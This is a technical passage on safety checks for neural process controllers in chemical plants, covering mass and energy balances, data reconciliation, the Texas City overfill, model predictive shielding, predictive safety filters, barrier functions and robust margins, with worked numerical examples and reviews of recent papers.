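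Suppose the meters on a vessel read 100 m³/h in and 85 m³/h out, while the level reads steady. The residual is 15 m³/h. If the flow meters are right, the level transmitter has stuck and the vessel is filling at 15 m³/h, so with 30 m³ of free volume it will overflow in two hours.

The threshold has to allow for measurement error. If each flow meter has a standard error of 2%, the errors are 2 and 1.7 m³/h, and the standard deviation of their difference is

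$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.6\ \text{m}^3/\text{h}.$$

The residual of 15 m³/h is therefore about 5.7 standard deviations from zero. A threshold of three standard deviations would catch the fault, but with independent readings every minute it would also cause about four false alarms a day. A threshold of four standard deviations, or 10.5 m³/h, would still catch the fault and reduce false alarms to about one every eleven days.

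The level reading also adds noise, which matters most over short intervals. If each volume reading is off by about 0.2 m³, comparing two readings taken a minute apart gives an error of about 17 m³/h in the rate of change, which is larger than the fault. Over ten minutes, this error falls to 1.7 m³/h, and the residual is still 4.8 standard deviations from zero. The check therefore needs several minutes of data, which is fine when the overflow is two hours away but may be too slow for a small vessel.

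A slower leak into the free volume is much harder to detect. A surplus of 3 m³/h is only 1.1 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from noise in a single reading, but it would use up the 30 m³ of free volume in ten hours. Averaging helps if the meter errors vary randomly. With independent hourly readings, the average residual would reach three standard deviations after about seven hours, when the leak would already have used up 21 m³.

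Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias. Suppose 100 m³/h flows in and 97 m³/h flows out, but the outflow meter reads 3 m³/h too high and the level transmitter is stuck. The mass balance residual is then zero, even though the vessel gains 72 m³ a day.

A large residual doesn't identify the faulty instrument either. In the first example, the inflow meter could be reading high or the outflow meter low, in which case the vessel isn't filling. Liquid could also be leaking out at 15 m³/h. An operator would respond differently to each, but one balance gives the same residual for all three.

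Balances can also test a soft sensor. Suppose a distillation column receives 10 t/h of feed containing 2% impurity, or 200 kg/h. The waste stream removes 120 kg/h of it. A network estimates that the 8 t/h of product contains 0.1% impurity, which accounts for another 8 kg/h and leaves 72 kg/h missing. If the product really contained 1%, the balance would close. But the check is not precise enough to confirm the 0.1%, because a 5% error in the measured impurity of the feed amounts to 10 kg/h, more than the network's estimate for the product.

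### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The workers were using a conventional control system, not a neural controller, but the level reading was plausible but wrong in a way that a mass balance would have contradicted.

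According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The board's investigators worked out the true levels afterwards.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, after filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
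| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter measured the liquid's buoyant force on a body immersed in it. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, and hot liquid is less dense. In tests after the accident, the submerged instrument read 100% at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. At the temperature in the base of the tower, the specific gravity was about 0.55, which is 78% of 0.705 and matches the final reading of 78%. Nobody had updated the instrument's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process.

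The reading therefore fell slowly as the liquid heated up, and it stayed in range. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the error looked like normal behaviour. The transmitter's high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startups. A separate high-level switch failed.

The flow readings contradicted the falling level reading. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and the display showed 4,100 leaving. The 4,100 was false, since the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving, but even these readings implied a surplus of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 m³/h. If the displayed flows stayed near those values, the surplus would have reached about 300 m³, roughly half of the tower's total volume, by 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to leave.

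The control system did not calculate this balance, and it showed the flows in and out on separate screens. The CSB concluded that this display made it harder for the operator to recognise that liquid needed to be sent out. It also found that the startup procedure neither instructed operators to calculate a balance nor explained how. After the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, HSE had already recommended material balance summaries where appropriate. The CSB told the refinery to "configure control board displays to clearly indicate material balance for distillation towers", and to fit towers with safeguards such as several level indicators and suitable automatic controls.

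A balance alarm might have needed some care during startup, when liquid also has to fill pipes and heat exchangers. The day operator didn't know that the night shift had already filled these, so a surplus may have seemed normal to him at first, but it would have been much harder to explain after nearly three hours.

The last few minutes also show why a mass balance alone is not enough. By 1:04 p.m., more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, so a mass balance would have shown the mass in the tower falling. The level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated, and ten minutes later it spilled over the top. The specific gravities in the report imply that the same mass takes up about 22% more room at 149 °C (300 °F) than when cold.

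Even with the false reading, the automatic loop that the procedure called for would have opened the outlet valve, because it was meant to hold the level at 50% and the reading never fell below 78%. A network trained on the unit's records might have done worse. In 15 of the last 19 startups, the level rose beyond the transmitter's range, and operators often kept the outlet valve in manual. A network that imitated them would probably have learned to do the same.

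### The energy balance

An energy balance compares the heat released in a reactor with the heat removed and the heat stored. For the invented reactor that ran away earlier, the residual is

$$r_E = Q - U(T - T_c) - C\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta t},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated heat release, $U$ is the heat-transfer coefficient of 25 kW/K, $T$ and $T_c$ are the reactor and jacket temperatures, and $C$ is the heat capacity of 20,000 kJ/K. A real balance would also include the heat that flows in with the feed and out with the product, and losses through the walls.

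Nobody measures $Q$ directly, so it has to come from an estimate, perhaps by a soft sensor that uses the feed rate and composition. Suppose such a sensor tells the network that the reaction releases 150 kW. The reactor is holding steady at 350 K with its jacket at 342 K, so the jacket must be removing 200 kW, and the residual is −50 kW. With a standard error of 0.3 K on each thermometer, the calculated heat removal has a standard error of about 10.6 kW, so the mismatch is 4.7 standard deviations. The check could flag the wrong estimate before the network acted on it by warming the jacket to 344 K. (A jacket thermometer that read 2 K low would produce the same residual, so the alarm would not prove that the soft sensor was at fault.)

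If the network maps temperatures directly to a command, it may produce no estimate of heat release to compare with the balances. The readings are then all consistent, and the 344 K command passes the balance check. Catching it requires a separate check that predicts the command's effect.

### Data reconciliation and gross errors

Large plants have many meters and many balances, which overlap. Data reconciliation uses all of them together. It adjusts the measurements as little as possible until they satisfy every balance, and it adjusts accurate instruments less than inaccurate ones. For measurements $z_i$ with standard errors $\sigma_i$, it finds the values $x_i$ that

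$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x) = 0,$$

where $g(x) = 0$ stands for the balance equations. Stanley notes that the method normally assumes a steady state, with a change in tank level treated as if it were another flow.

If a program treats the steady level in the vessel example as correct, it has to make the two flows equal, so it lowers the inflow from 100 to 91.3 m³/h and raises the outflow from 85 to 91.3 m³/h. These figures balance, but they are badly wrong if the level transmitter has stuck, because the vessel is still filling at 15 m³/h. A network that received only the reconciled values could not detect the problem.

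For this reason, engineers test for gross errors, meaning errors too large to be ordinary noise. The simplest test squares the residual and divides it by its variance. Here that gives

$$\frac{15^2}{2^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 33.$$

If the errors were random and normally distributed, this number would exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time, so above 6.6 the program should reject the data rather than adjust them. The same idea extends to a combined test of several balances.

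Several balances can also help locate the error. Stanley describes a pipeline with six flow meters in a row and a balance between each neighbouring pair. If the third meter reads too high, the balances on either side of it are off in opposite directions. A leak between the second and third meters affects only the balance between them. But this doesn't always work at the ends of the line. If the first meter reads too high, only the first balance is off, just as with a leak between the first and second meters.

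Reconciliation compares each meter with all the others, but it also spreads one meter's error to the rest. If the third meter reads 6 m³/h too high and all six are equally accurate, reconciliation lowers that reading by 5 and raises each of the other five by 1, making five good readings slightly wrong. Stanley calls this smearing. He checked the raw balance residuals first because simple limits on the adjustments might miss bad data.

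He tested the approach on a simulated network of water pipes with eight flow and pressure sensors and three valves. One sensor at a time was faulty, and a neural network had to identify it and say whether it read too high or too low, or report normal operation. The raw readings worked better than the reconciled adjustments when the errors were close to the normal noise, with fewer than 1% of cases misclassified in the best runs. For errors that were large compared with the noise, the adjustments worked better, but the misclassification rate never fell below about 4%.

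Reconciliation therefore gave no advantage with small errors, which are the most believable kind. Stanley thought a much larger training set might change this. The tests also covered only one fault at a time in a steady simulated system, so they provide little evidence about a plant during startup. Stanley gives four hours to a day as the typical averaging time for plant data, which is longer than the two hours the vessel in the example would take to overflow.

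The method also depends on knowing how accurate each instrument is, which isn't always possible. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) applies reconciliation to reported power generation, demand and cross-border flows, and notes that none of the grid operators documents the uncertainty of its data. If engineers give a biased meter a standard error that is too small, reconciliation will shift the good readings towards the biased one.

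Some errors satisfy the balances exactly, so no threshold on the residual can detect them. If both flow meters on the vessel read 10 m³/h too high, the residual is still zero. *NeuroForge* (2026) describes the same limitation in a monitor for neural networks that simulate fluid flow. The monitor tests whether a predicted flow obeys the equations of motion. Adding a constant to the pressure everywhere doesn't change its residual, so the monitor can neither detect nor correct that error.

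### When the balance itself is wrong

Mass is conserved whatever happens in a plant, but the parameters in an energy balance can change. Deposits often build up on heat-transfer surfaces, which engineers call fouling, and make it harder for heat to pass through. Suppose fouling cuts the invented reactor's heat-transfer coefficient $U$ from 25 to 20 kW/K. With the reaction releasing 200 kW at 350 K, the highest jacket temperature that still has a steady state is

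$$T_{c,\max} = 340 + 10\ln\frac{U}{20},$$

which falls from 342.2 K to 340 K.

A check that still uses 25 kW/K will pass any jacket temperature up to 342.2 K, including the usual 342 K. At that setting, the fouled jacket removes only 160 kW from a reactor at 350 K. The other 40 kW warms the contents by 0.12 K per minute at first, and the reactor eventually runs away. The network may well make the same error as the check, because both are based on how the reactor behaved when it was clean.

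Once the reactor starts to warm, the energy residual grows to about 40 kW in size, so the balance can still give a warning. But a stronger reaction would produce a similar residual. Measuring the heat the coolant carries away, from its flow rate and its inlet and outlet temperatures, distinguishes the two cases. If 5 kg/s of water flows through the jacket, 200 kW warms it by about 9.5 K and 160 kW by about 7.6 K. Dividing the 160 kW by the 8 K difference between reactor and jacket gives the true coefficient of 20 kW/K.

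An error of 0.4 K in the coolant's temperature rise shifts the calculated coefficient by about 1 kW/K, which moves the critical jacket temperature by about 0.5 K. That is more than the 0.2 K margin the clean reactor had in normal operation. The jacket also stores heat while its temperature is changing, so the calculation is most accurate when the temperatures are steady.

The check's accuracy also depends on how it estimates heat release. Suppose the coefficient has fallen only to 22 kW/K, and the reactor is steady at 350 K with its jacket at 340.9 K. A check that calculates heat release from the temperature difference and the old coefficient gets 227 kW instead of 200. It still finds the correct limit for the jacket temperature, about 341 K, because the limit depends only on the ratio of heat release to heat removal, and the check overestimates both by the same proportion. A check that calculates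 heat release from the feed data gets the correct 200 kW, but it still uses the old coefficient for heat removal, so it sets the limit at 342.2 K, which is too high to be safe.

Regularly refitting the coefficient to plant data can give wrong values if the equations leave something out. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) tested this with a model that lacked one term. Methods that fitted the model to all the data absorbed the missing term into a physical parameter and biased it by 0.43. A method that first found the region where the model held, and fitted only there, reduced the bias to 0.0025. It became less reliable when the missing term left little of the data unaffected. In the reactor, an engineer who left out a side reaction could similarly mistake its extra heat for fouling.

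A mismatch can come from a bad sensor or a bad model. *SEAM* (2026) calculates how much the sensor readings would have to change to remove the mismatch, and how much the model's parameters would have to change instead. The smaller change points to the likely cause. In a simulation of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the sensor explanation was better by a factor of 18.4 when one region's sensor readings were shifted by five standard deviations, and the model explanation was better by a factor of 12.6 when a model parameter was wrong. Each test had only one kind of error, and a fouled reactor with a drifting thermometer, which has both, would be harder to diagnose.

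*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) uses observers, which track a plant's state over time, to estimate analyser drift and a coolant supply fault in a chemical reactor. The method estimates each fault separately, treating the other fault and uncertainty in the reaction rate as disturbances.

### Tests on learned models

No published test seems to have counted how many wrong commands a balance check catches on a working neural process controller. Recent work has tested related ideas on learned sensors and plant models.

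*Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) describes a network that estimates gas concentrations and then reconstructs the sensor signals those concentrations should have produced. The experiment altered one signal at a time, either by adding an offset of up to one standard deviation to imitate faults such as contamination and thermal drift, or by shrinking the signal to as little as a fifth of its size to imitate a loss of sensitivity. The network's reconstruction didn't match the altered signal, which revealed the fault. Adding physical constraints made detection more sensitive.

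Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, address soft-sensor inputs that look normal but are wrong, for example because a flow meter has drifted. Their method estimates each measurement from other measurements, without using balance equations, and compares the estimate with the reading. Before training, a language model reads the plant's documents and describes how each variable is measured and used, which helps the method choose suitable references. The running system does not use the language model.

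The documents matter because two readings that agree may share the same fault. They might come from one instrument, or one might be calculated from the other. Balances have the same problem. If a control system calculates the outflow by subtracting the level change from the inflow, the mass balance will always close, regardless of what happens in the vessel.

When a reading differs from its reference by more than is usual in clean data, the method moves the reading towards the reference. Across several industrial prediction tasks, this cut the average error by 30.7% on real test data and by 80.3% on data with planted errors. The gap suggests that planted errors are easier to correct than real faults, or that many of the prediction errors on real data were not caused by faulty readings.

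Automatic correction could also hide a real hot spot in a reactor from the controller. If only one thermometer detects it, that reading will conflict with the others just as a faulty one would, and the method might correct it as an error. The method holds back from correcting when many readings deviate together. This is sensible during a real change in operation, but it could let through a fault that affects many sensors at once. Zong and colleagues measured prediction error, so their results don't show how often either problem would happen.

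A different approach builds the balance into the network. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) models a batch reactor in which substance A turns into B, and B into C. Each unit of A makes two of B, so the quantity

$$2c_A + c_B + c_C$$

stays constant, where each $c$ is a concentration. The method forces the network's predictions to satisfy this mass balance. This rules out predictions that create or destroy material, but it also means that the same balance can no longer reveal an error in the network. If the network predicts 0.1 units too much C and 0.1 too little B, the sum is still right. Both reactions release heat, so this network would underestimate how much heat the remaining B could still give off.

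In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) measured how much a model can get wrong while satisfying its mass balances. They simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, a chemical used in paints and glues, and trained two kinds of model on its data. One kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the reaction rates, and the other was entirely a neural network. Both fitted the plant's measurements accurately. An optimiser then used each model to choose the most profitable feed rates, gas recycling and reactor temperature within fixed bounds.

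The simulated plant has a single best operating point, but the trained models produced many false ones. In the worst case, the setpoints from the model with mass balances reduced the plant's profit by nearly 30%, and those from the purely neural model reduced it by more than 50%. Training could cause the problem even with noise-free data. When Dake and colleagues started from network weights that gave the right optimum, further training sometimes moved the model to weights that gave a much worse one.

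The study measured profit rather than safety, and its worst cases don't show how often such errors would be dangerous. But the setpoints were within their bounds, and the first model's predictions satisfied its mass balances exactly, so checking the predictions against those balances would not have revealed any errors.

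## Predicting the effect of a command before it is sent

The simplest way to catch a bad command that passes the balance checks, such as 344 K for the jacket of the hypothetical reactor, is to simulate the plant from its present state with the command held constant. The program rejects the command if the simulated plant crosses a limit. Better checks also test whether the plant could still be returned to a safe state after carrying out the command.

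### Forward simulation and its horizon

A simulation covers a limited period and can end before a dangerous condition appears. With the jacket at 344 K, the reactor takes about 70 minutes to reach the dangerous temperature of 380 K. A simulation of the next 30 minutes ends at about 354 K, below the alarm temperature, so the program releases the command.

The program gets more chances to predict an accident if it repeats the simulation every minute, even when the command hasn't changed. With a 30-minute horizon, it first predicts that the reactor will reach 380 K at about minute 40, and cooling at the permitted rate still works until minute 55. With a 10-minute horizon, it first predicts this at about minute 60, which is too late. The horizon therefore has to be longer than the time between the last chance to recover and the accident, which is about 15 minutes for this reactor. The tank is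 a much simpler process but needs 25 minutes, because the surplus inflow takes that long to fill it from 45.8 m³ to overflowing.

A very long horizon causes false vetoes. To start a cold batch, the network sets the jacket to 350 K and turns it down later. If the program assumes that the jacket stays at 350 K, the simulated reactor passes 380 K in about 45 minutes, so with a 70-minute horizon the program would block every normal start-up. The program could instead simulate the network's own later commands. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a similar check, which predicts how a construction vehicle and a learned speed controller will behave together.

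A veto also requires a replacement command, and the previous one is no use if it was the same.

An early version of this check was designed for faulty computers rather than trained networks. In *A Study of Failure Models in Feedback Control Systems*, Cunha, Maia and colleagues (2001) injected faults into the controller of an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They studied whether feedback, which compensates for outside disturbances, also compensates for controller faults. Cunha and Rela (2002) built on this in *On the Use of Disaster Prediction for Failure-Tolerance in Feedback Control Systems*, noting that some wrong commands last too long or are too far off for feedback to correct. They added a program called an Oracle, which predicts how the pendulum would behave under the failed controller and triggers recovery only when the control algorithm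 will no longer be able to compensate.

Unlike a fixed range, this test accounts for the plant's state. But a pendulum is an easier case than a reactor. It falls quickly and follows well-known equations, so the prediction can be short and accurate.

### Testing a backup

Model predictive shielding does not require predicting the network's later commands. The program simulates one step with each proposed command, then switches the simulation to a backup policy, such as cooling the jacket as fast as the rate limit permits. If the backup brings the simulated plant into a region known to be safe, the program sends the network's command. Otherwise, it applies the backup to the real plant. The backup can be any policy, even another trained network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed this method for learned robot controllers.

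For the reactor, the known safe region could be a jacket at 330 K and contents at or below 360 K. In that region the jacket removes enough heat, and holding it at 330 K keeps the reactor cooling. The jacket takes 28 minutes to cool from 344 K to 330 K, so a 40-minute simulation is long enough. A normal start-up passes the test because the backup takes over after one simulated minute.

The shield also stops the runaway, but very late. It lets the 344 K command through every minute for nearly 55 minutes, until the reactor is almost at 358.9 K, and then cools as fast as permitted. The reactor passes the 360 K alarm before its temperature starts to fall. This delay is by design. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives two rules from the original work on shielding: the shield must always be correct by its own definition of safety, and it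 must interfere as little as possible. A shield that strictly follows the second rule lets a bad network take the plant to the edge of the recoverable states $R$.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter searches for a backup instead of testing a fixed one. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the standard form. If the network proposes $u^{\text{net}}$, the filter solves

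$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \lVert u_0 - u^{\text{net}} \rVert^2$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x_{\text{now}}, \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \qquad g(x_i, u_i) \le 0, \qquad x_N \in S_f.$$

The predicted states start at the plant's current state and follow the model $f$ for $N$ steps. The function $g$ collects the limits on temperatures, levels, commands and rates of change, and is at or below zero when the plant meets them. The last condition requires the final predicted state to be in the terminal set $S_f$, from which a simple local controller can keep the plant within its limits forever.

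The filter sends only $u_0$ to the plant. If some backup sequence can start with the network's command, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the filter sends that command unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the nearest command for which a backup exists. At the next step, it measures the plant again and repeats the calculation.

This design gives more than a fresh check every minute. Suppose the filter finds the sequence $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ now, and the plant moves to $x_1$ as predicted. At the next step, the rest of the old sequence is still available, and it still leads to $x_N$ in the terminal set. Adding one command from the local controller gives

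$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; \kappa(x_N),$$

where $\kappa$ is the local controller. This new sequence has the right length, meets every limit and ends in $S_f$ again. A solution therefore exists at the next step whatever the network proposes, and by repeating the argument, at every later step too. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

The argument assumes that the model and the measured state are exact, since otherwise the plant won't land on $x_1$. It also assumes that the local controller keeps the plant inside $S_f$ without breaking any limit, including the rate limit, and that a solution exists when the filter is first switched on. The optimiser must also find a solution in time, although if it fails once, the filter can send the next command from its last backup. For a linear model with linear limits, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves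 reliably. A nonlinear reactor usually makes the problem nonconvex, and then the optimiser can miss a solution that exists.

A proper terminal set also makes a filter with too short a horizon intervene too early instead of too late. Suppose the filter has a horizon of only 10 minutes, and $S_f$ contains the states with the jacket at 342 K and the reactor at or below 354 K, from which the reactor settles back to 350 K. The filter will then intervene after about half an hour, when the reactor is at about 354 K. This is more than 20 minutes earlier than necessary, but it is safe. The forward simulation with the same horizon missed the runaway until it was too late.

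### Barrier functions and the Simplex arrangement

A control barrier function avoids simulating a long sequence. It is a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In the discrete form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the filter picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies

$$b(f(x_k,u_k)) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha(b(x_k)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero and never exceeds its argument. If $\alpha(b) = 0.1\,b$, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The plant can approach the boundary but can't cross it.

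The tank already has a suitable function. With $V$ in m³ and a surplus inflow $q$ in m³/h, it is

$$b = 50 - V - \frac{q^2}{24},$$

which is the volume that would remain free if the inflow fell at the fastest permitted rate from now on. Cutting the inflow at that rate never reduces $b$, so the filter always has an acceptable command. At an inflow of 20 m³/h, each minute uses up about 0.17 m³ of margin. The filter therefore starts to reduce the inflow when the margin falls below 1.7 m³, at a volume of about 44.2 m³. A predictive filter would wait until 45.8 m³ and then cut at the full rate.

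A reactor with ten interacting variables has no such formula, and finding a valid $b$ for a nonlinear plant is generally difficult. Computing the largest safe set directly on a grid of states also gives the boundary, but the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and ten need $10^{20}$. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* trains a neural network to serve as the barrier function, using operating data labelled safe or unsafe, and applies the method to a chemical process example. Real plants have few records of unsafe operation, so the unsafe examples would probably have to come from a simulator.

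In the Simplex arrangement, an untrusted controller runs the plant while a trusted one stands by. Switching logic transfers control to the trusted controller when the plant gets too close to the edge of the region from which that controller can still recover it. In a process plant, the network might be the untrusted controller and a conventional PID loop the trusted one. This arrangement requires verifying the trusted controller, the region and the switching logic, but not the network. Shielding is a version of this that uses a simulation to decide when to switch.

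| | Needs in advance | Calculates at each step | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Plant model, small terminal set | A whole backup sequence | Smallest possible change, often late |
| Barrier function | Plant model, valid function $b$ | One step ahead | Slows the approach to the boundary |
| Simplex | Trusted controller, region where it can recover the plant | Whether to switch | Replaces the network's command entirely |

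The predictive filter looks the most practical for most process plants that have a good model. Process control already uses predictive controllers that solve similar problems, and the terminal set can be much smaller than the region the filter protects. Simplex makes sense where a well-tested conventional controller is already installed, but it can disrupt production because even a slightly unsafe command causes a full switch to that controller.

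### The process safeness index

Chemical engineers have also tried to combine many limits in one number. Albalawi, Durand and Christofides introduced the Safeness Index $S(x)$, which gives the level of danger of a plant state. According to *Safeness Index-Based Economic Model Predictive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2018), engineers can derive it from first-principles models or from a safety analysis such as a HAZOP. A predictive controller then chooses the most profitable commands for which

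$$S(x(t)) \le S_{\text{TH}}$$

over the whole prediction, where $S_{\text{TH}}$ is a threshold. If the plant exceeds the threshold by enough, the same number can trigger alarms, emergency shutdown or relief. This could make the outer layers respond to dangerous combinations of values, which single-variable limits miss.

The condition resembles a barrier function but, unlike one, it allows states below the threshold from which the plant will go above it whatever the controller does. If the index is a hard limit, the controller may then have no acceptable command. The 2018 paper fixes this by fitting smaller regions inside the safe one, each with a control law that provably keeps the plant inside that region when there are no disturbances. *Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* gives a weaker guarantee, that the controllers will bring the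 plant back below the threshold whenever it goes above.

In *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, Garcia (2021) tested the index in simulations of a high-pressure vessel with a relief valve and of part of an ammonia plant. In the vessel study, the controller had to keep conditions safe without the relief valve opening. The index shapes the controller's own choices in this work, so engineers would have to put the same condition into a separate filter to check a neural controller.

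### Violation rates in simulated tests

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent numbers in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*. They learned the filter's limits by reinforcement learning instead of deriving them from a plant model. The filter still solves a quadratic program, but a network with a fixed number of solver steps approximates the solution. They compared this filter with an ordinary predictive safety filter and one made from a plain neural network.

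One of the three test systems, a simulated laboratory rig of four connected tanks with two pumps, resembled a process plant. A conventional controller with added random errors supplied the commands. Without a filter, the levels or commands broke their limits in 41% of steps with moderate errors and 49% with large errors. Each of the three filters reduced this to zero in 100 runs.

The abstract says that the new learned filter is safer than the ordinary one and intervenes less, but the tank results don't support this. Both filters had zero violations, and the ordinary filter changed the commands much less. With moderate errors, the total squared change was 4.0 for the ordinary filter, 15.5 for the learned filter and 38.4 for the plain network. The learned filter did slightly better than the ordinary one only when a different controller held the pumps fully on for 50 steps.

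The ordinary filter did much worse at balancing a pole on a cart. In one tracking test, the controller broke the limits in 23% of steps without the filter and 68% with it. In harder tests, the ordinary filter's optimiser found no solution, while the learned filter had no violations. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to the ordinary filter's short horizon, which let it steer gradually into states from which it could no longer stay within the limits. The filter also used a linear model of a nonlinear system. But it failed on a simple moving mass too, where its linear model should have been exact. Recursive feasibility should prevent that failure, so some other condition, perhaps on the terminal set or the starting state, probably didn't hold.

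On the tanks, the learned filter needed about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.6 million for the ordinary filter. The difference matters for a small, fast robot, but a processor that does a billion operations a second would finish the larger calculation in about 3 milliseconds. That is well within the time available in a plant that updates its commands once a second or less often, at least with a linear model of this size.

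Yin and colleagues also offer a way to certify that the learned filter is safe. They search for the worst combination of a state in a chosen safe set and a command from the network. If even that combination leads to a next state inside the set, the filter is safe for every command at every later step. The exact search is hard, so they propose an approximation that can prove a filter safe but may fail to do so for some safe filters.

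This idea is useful because most learned filters have no proof at all, but "model-free" describes only the training. The certificate requires the plant's linear equations and assumes that the solver runs until it converges. The fast version takes about ten solver steps and may not converge. Yin and colleagues report no certificate result for any of the three systems, so the zero violations were only measured in simulation. 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3% of runs.

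Other studies have tested related methods on simulated reactors. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, computed a set of states from which some command can always keep the reactor inside the set. They used this set in the reward and to choose starting states for training. During operation, a backup table built from the set supplies commands that keep the reactor stable, and the network trains again whenever the reactor leaves the set. They report stable operation and much more efficient training. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) develops this method into a "Safety Supervisor" and tests it with and without uncertainty.

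*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) builds the safety condition into the learning method to avoid the computation of solving an extra optimisation problem. This leaves no separate program to stop a bad command if the training didn't fully succeed.

None of these tests ran on an operating chemical, energy or water plant.

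### Training a network behind a filter

Engineers can also leave the filter in place during training, so that the network learns in a plant that never carries out an unsafe command. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not limit how good the network can become, although many researchers expected it to. If the training method converges to the best policy in the filtered plant, that policy and the filter together perform as well as the best controller that never breaks the limits.

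The proof requires a perfect filter, one that blocks a command only when the command would take the plant out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. It also requires that the plant's behaviour stay the same and that training start inside this set. In the invented reactor, a shield that acts only at 358.9 K is close to such a filter, although many engineers would want it to act earlier. Real filters also block some safe commands, which the best policy may need, and real plants change as catalysts age and deposits build up.

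Oh and colleagues tested the theory on simulated cars that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting a wall, using five random starting points for each task. A filter that simulated a backup for each command allowed no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. A filter that needed less computation relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter.

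The zero result depended on a stopped car being safe. A reactor has no similarly simple safe state, because closing the feed valve leaves unreacted material inside that can still heat up.

A network trained behind a filter may also need it permanently. The plant never carries out the network's unsafe proposals, so the network may never learn to avoid making them. The theorem covers only operation through the same filter, and an engineer who switches it off for maintenance could expose the plant to commands that training never corrected. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that a network trained without the filter may repeatedly propose unsafe commands and trigger overrides, which makes the system oscillate. In the reactor, this could keep the temperature near the edge of $R$, with little room for a new disturbance.

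### Model errors and robust margins

The main objection to all these methods is that they can calculate correctly from wrong premises. If the tank's level sensor reads 0.5 m³ low, a filter that allows a measured volume of 45.8 m³ actually allows 46.3 m³, and the tank overflows by 0.5 m³. In the reactor, cooling at the permitted rate can still bring the temperature back under control at up to 358.9 K if the reaction releases the expected heat, but only up to about 357.3 K if it releases 10% more. A filter still using the higher limit would keep approving the 344 K command after the reactor had passed the lower one, and its output would look just as certain as before.

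Minimal interference makes this problem worse, because it lets the plant get close to the boundary before the filter acts. Engineers therefore add robust margins, so that the filter accounts for the worst error they consider possible. If the reactor's filter always calculates with 10% more heat than expected, it intervenes at 357.3 K, about six minutes earlier. This margin does not affect normal operation at 350 K, because full cooling can easily remove the extra heat there and the filter can still find a backup.

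Margins grow with the length of the prediction. Suppose the model is off by at most $w$ per step, and each step multiplies an existing deviation by at most $L$. After $i$ steps, the error is at most

$$e_i = w\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{i-1}),$$

and the filter has to keep the predicted state at least this far from each limit. In the tank, $L$ is 1, so errors simply add up. An error of 1 m³/h in the outflow amounts to less than 0.5 m³ after 28 minutes. In the reactor near 360 K, a deviation grows by about 9% a minute. An error of 17 kW in the heat balance warms the contents by only 0.05 K per minute, but after 28 minutes it has grown to almost 6 K. This calculation assumes that the backup follows a fixed plan. A backup that responds to new measurements along the way can manage with a smaller margin, because it corrects part of the error as it develops.

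In *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of margins in a simulated bioreactor that makes therapeutic antibodies. Each antibody carries sugar chains, and at least 35% of these chains must have a particular form. Profit is highest exactly at this limit. A simple controller adjusted the glucose in the feed, and a filter changed its commands when a model predicted a violation.

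| | Average loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.43 | Frequent violations |
| Filter without a margin | 1.06 | Milder but still frequent violations |
| Filter with a fixed margin | 1.28 | No violations, product far from the optimum |

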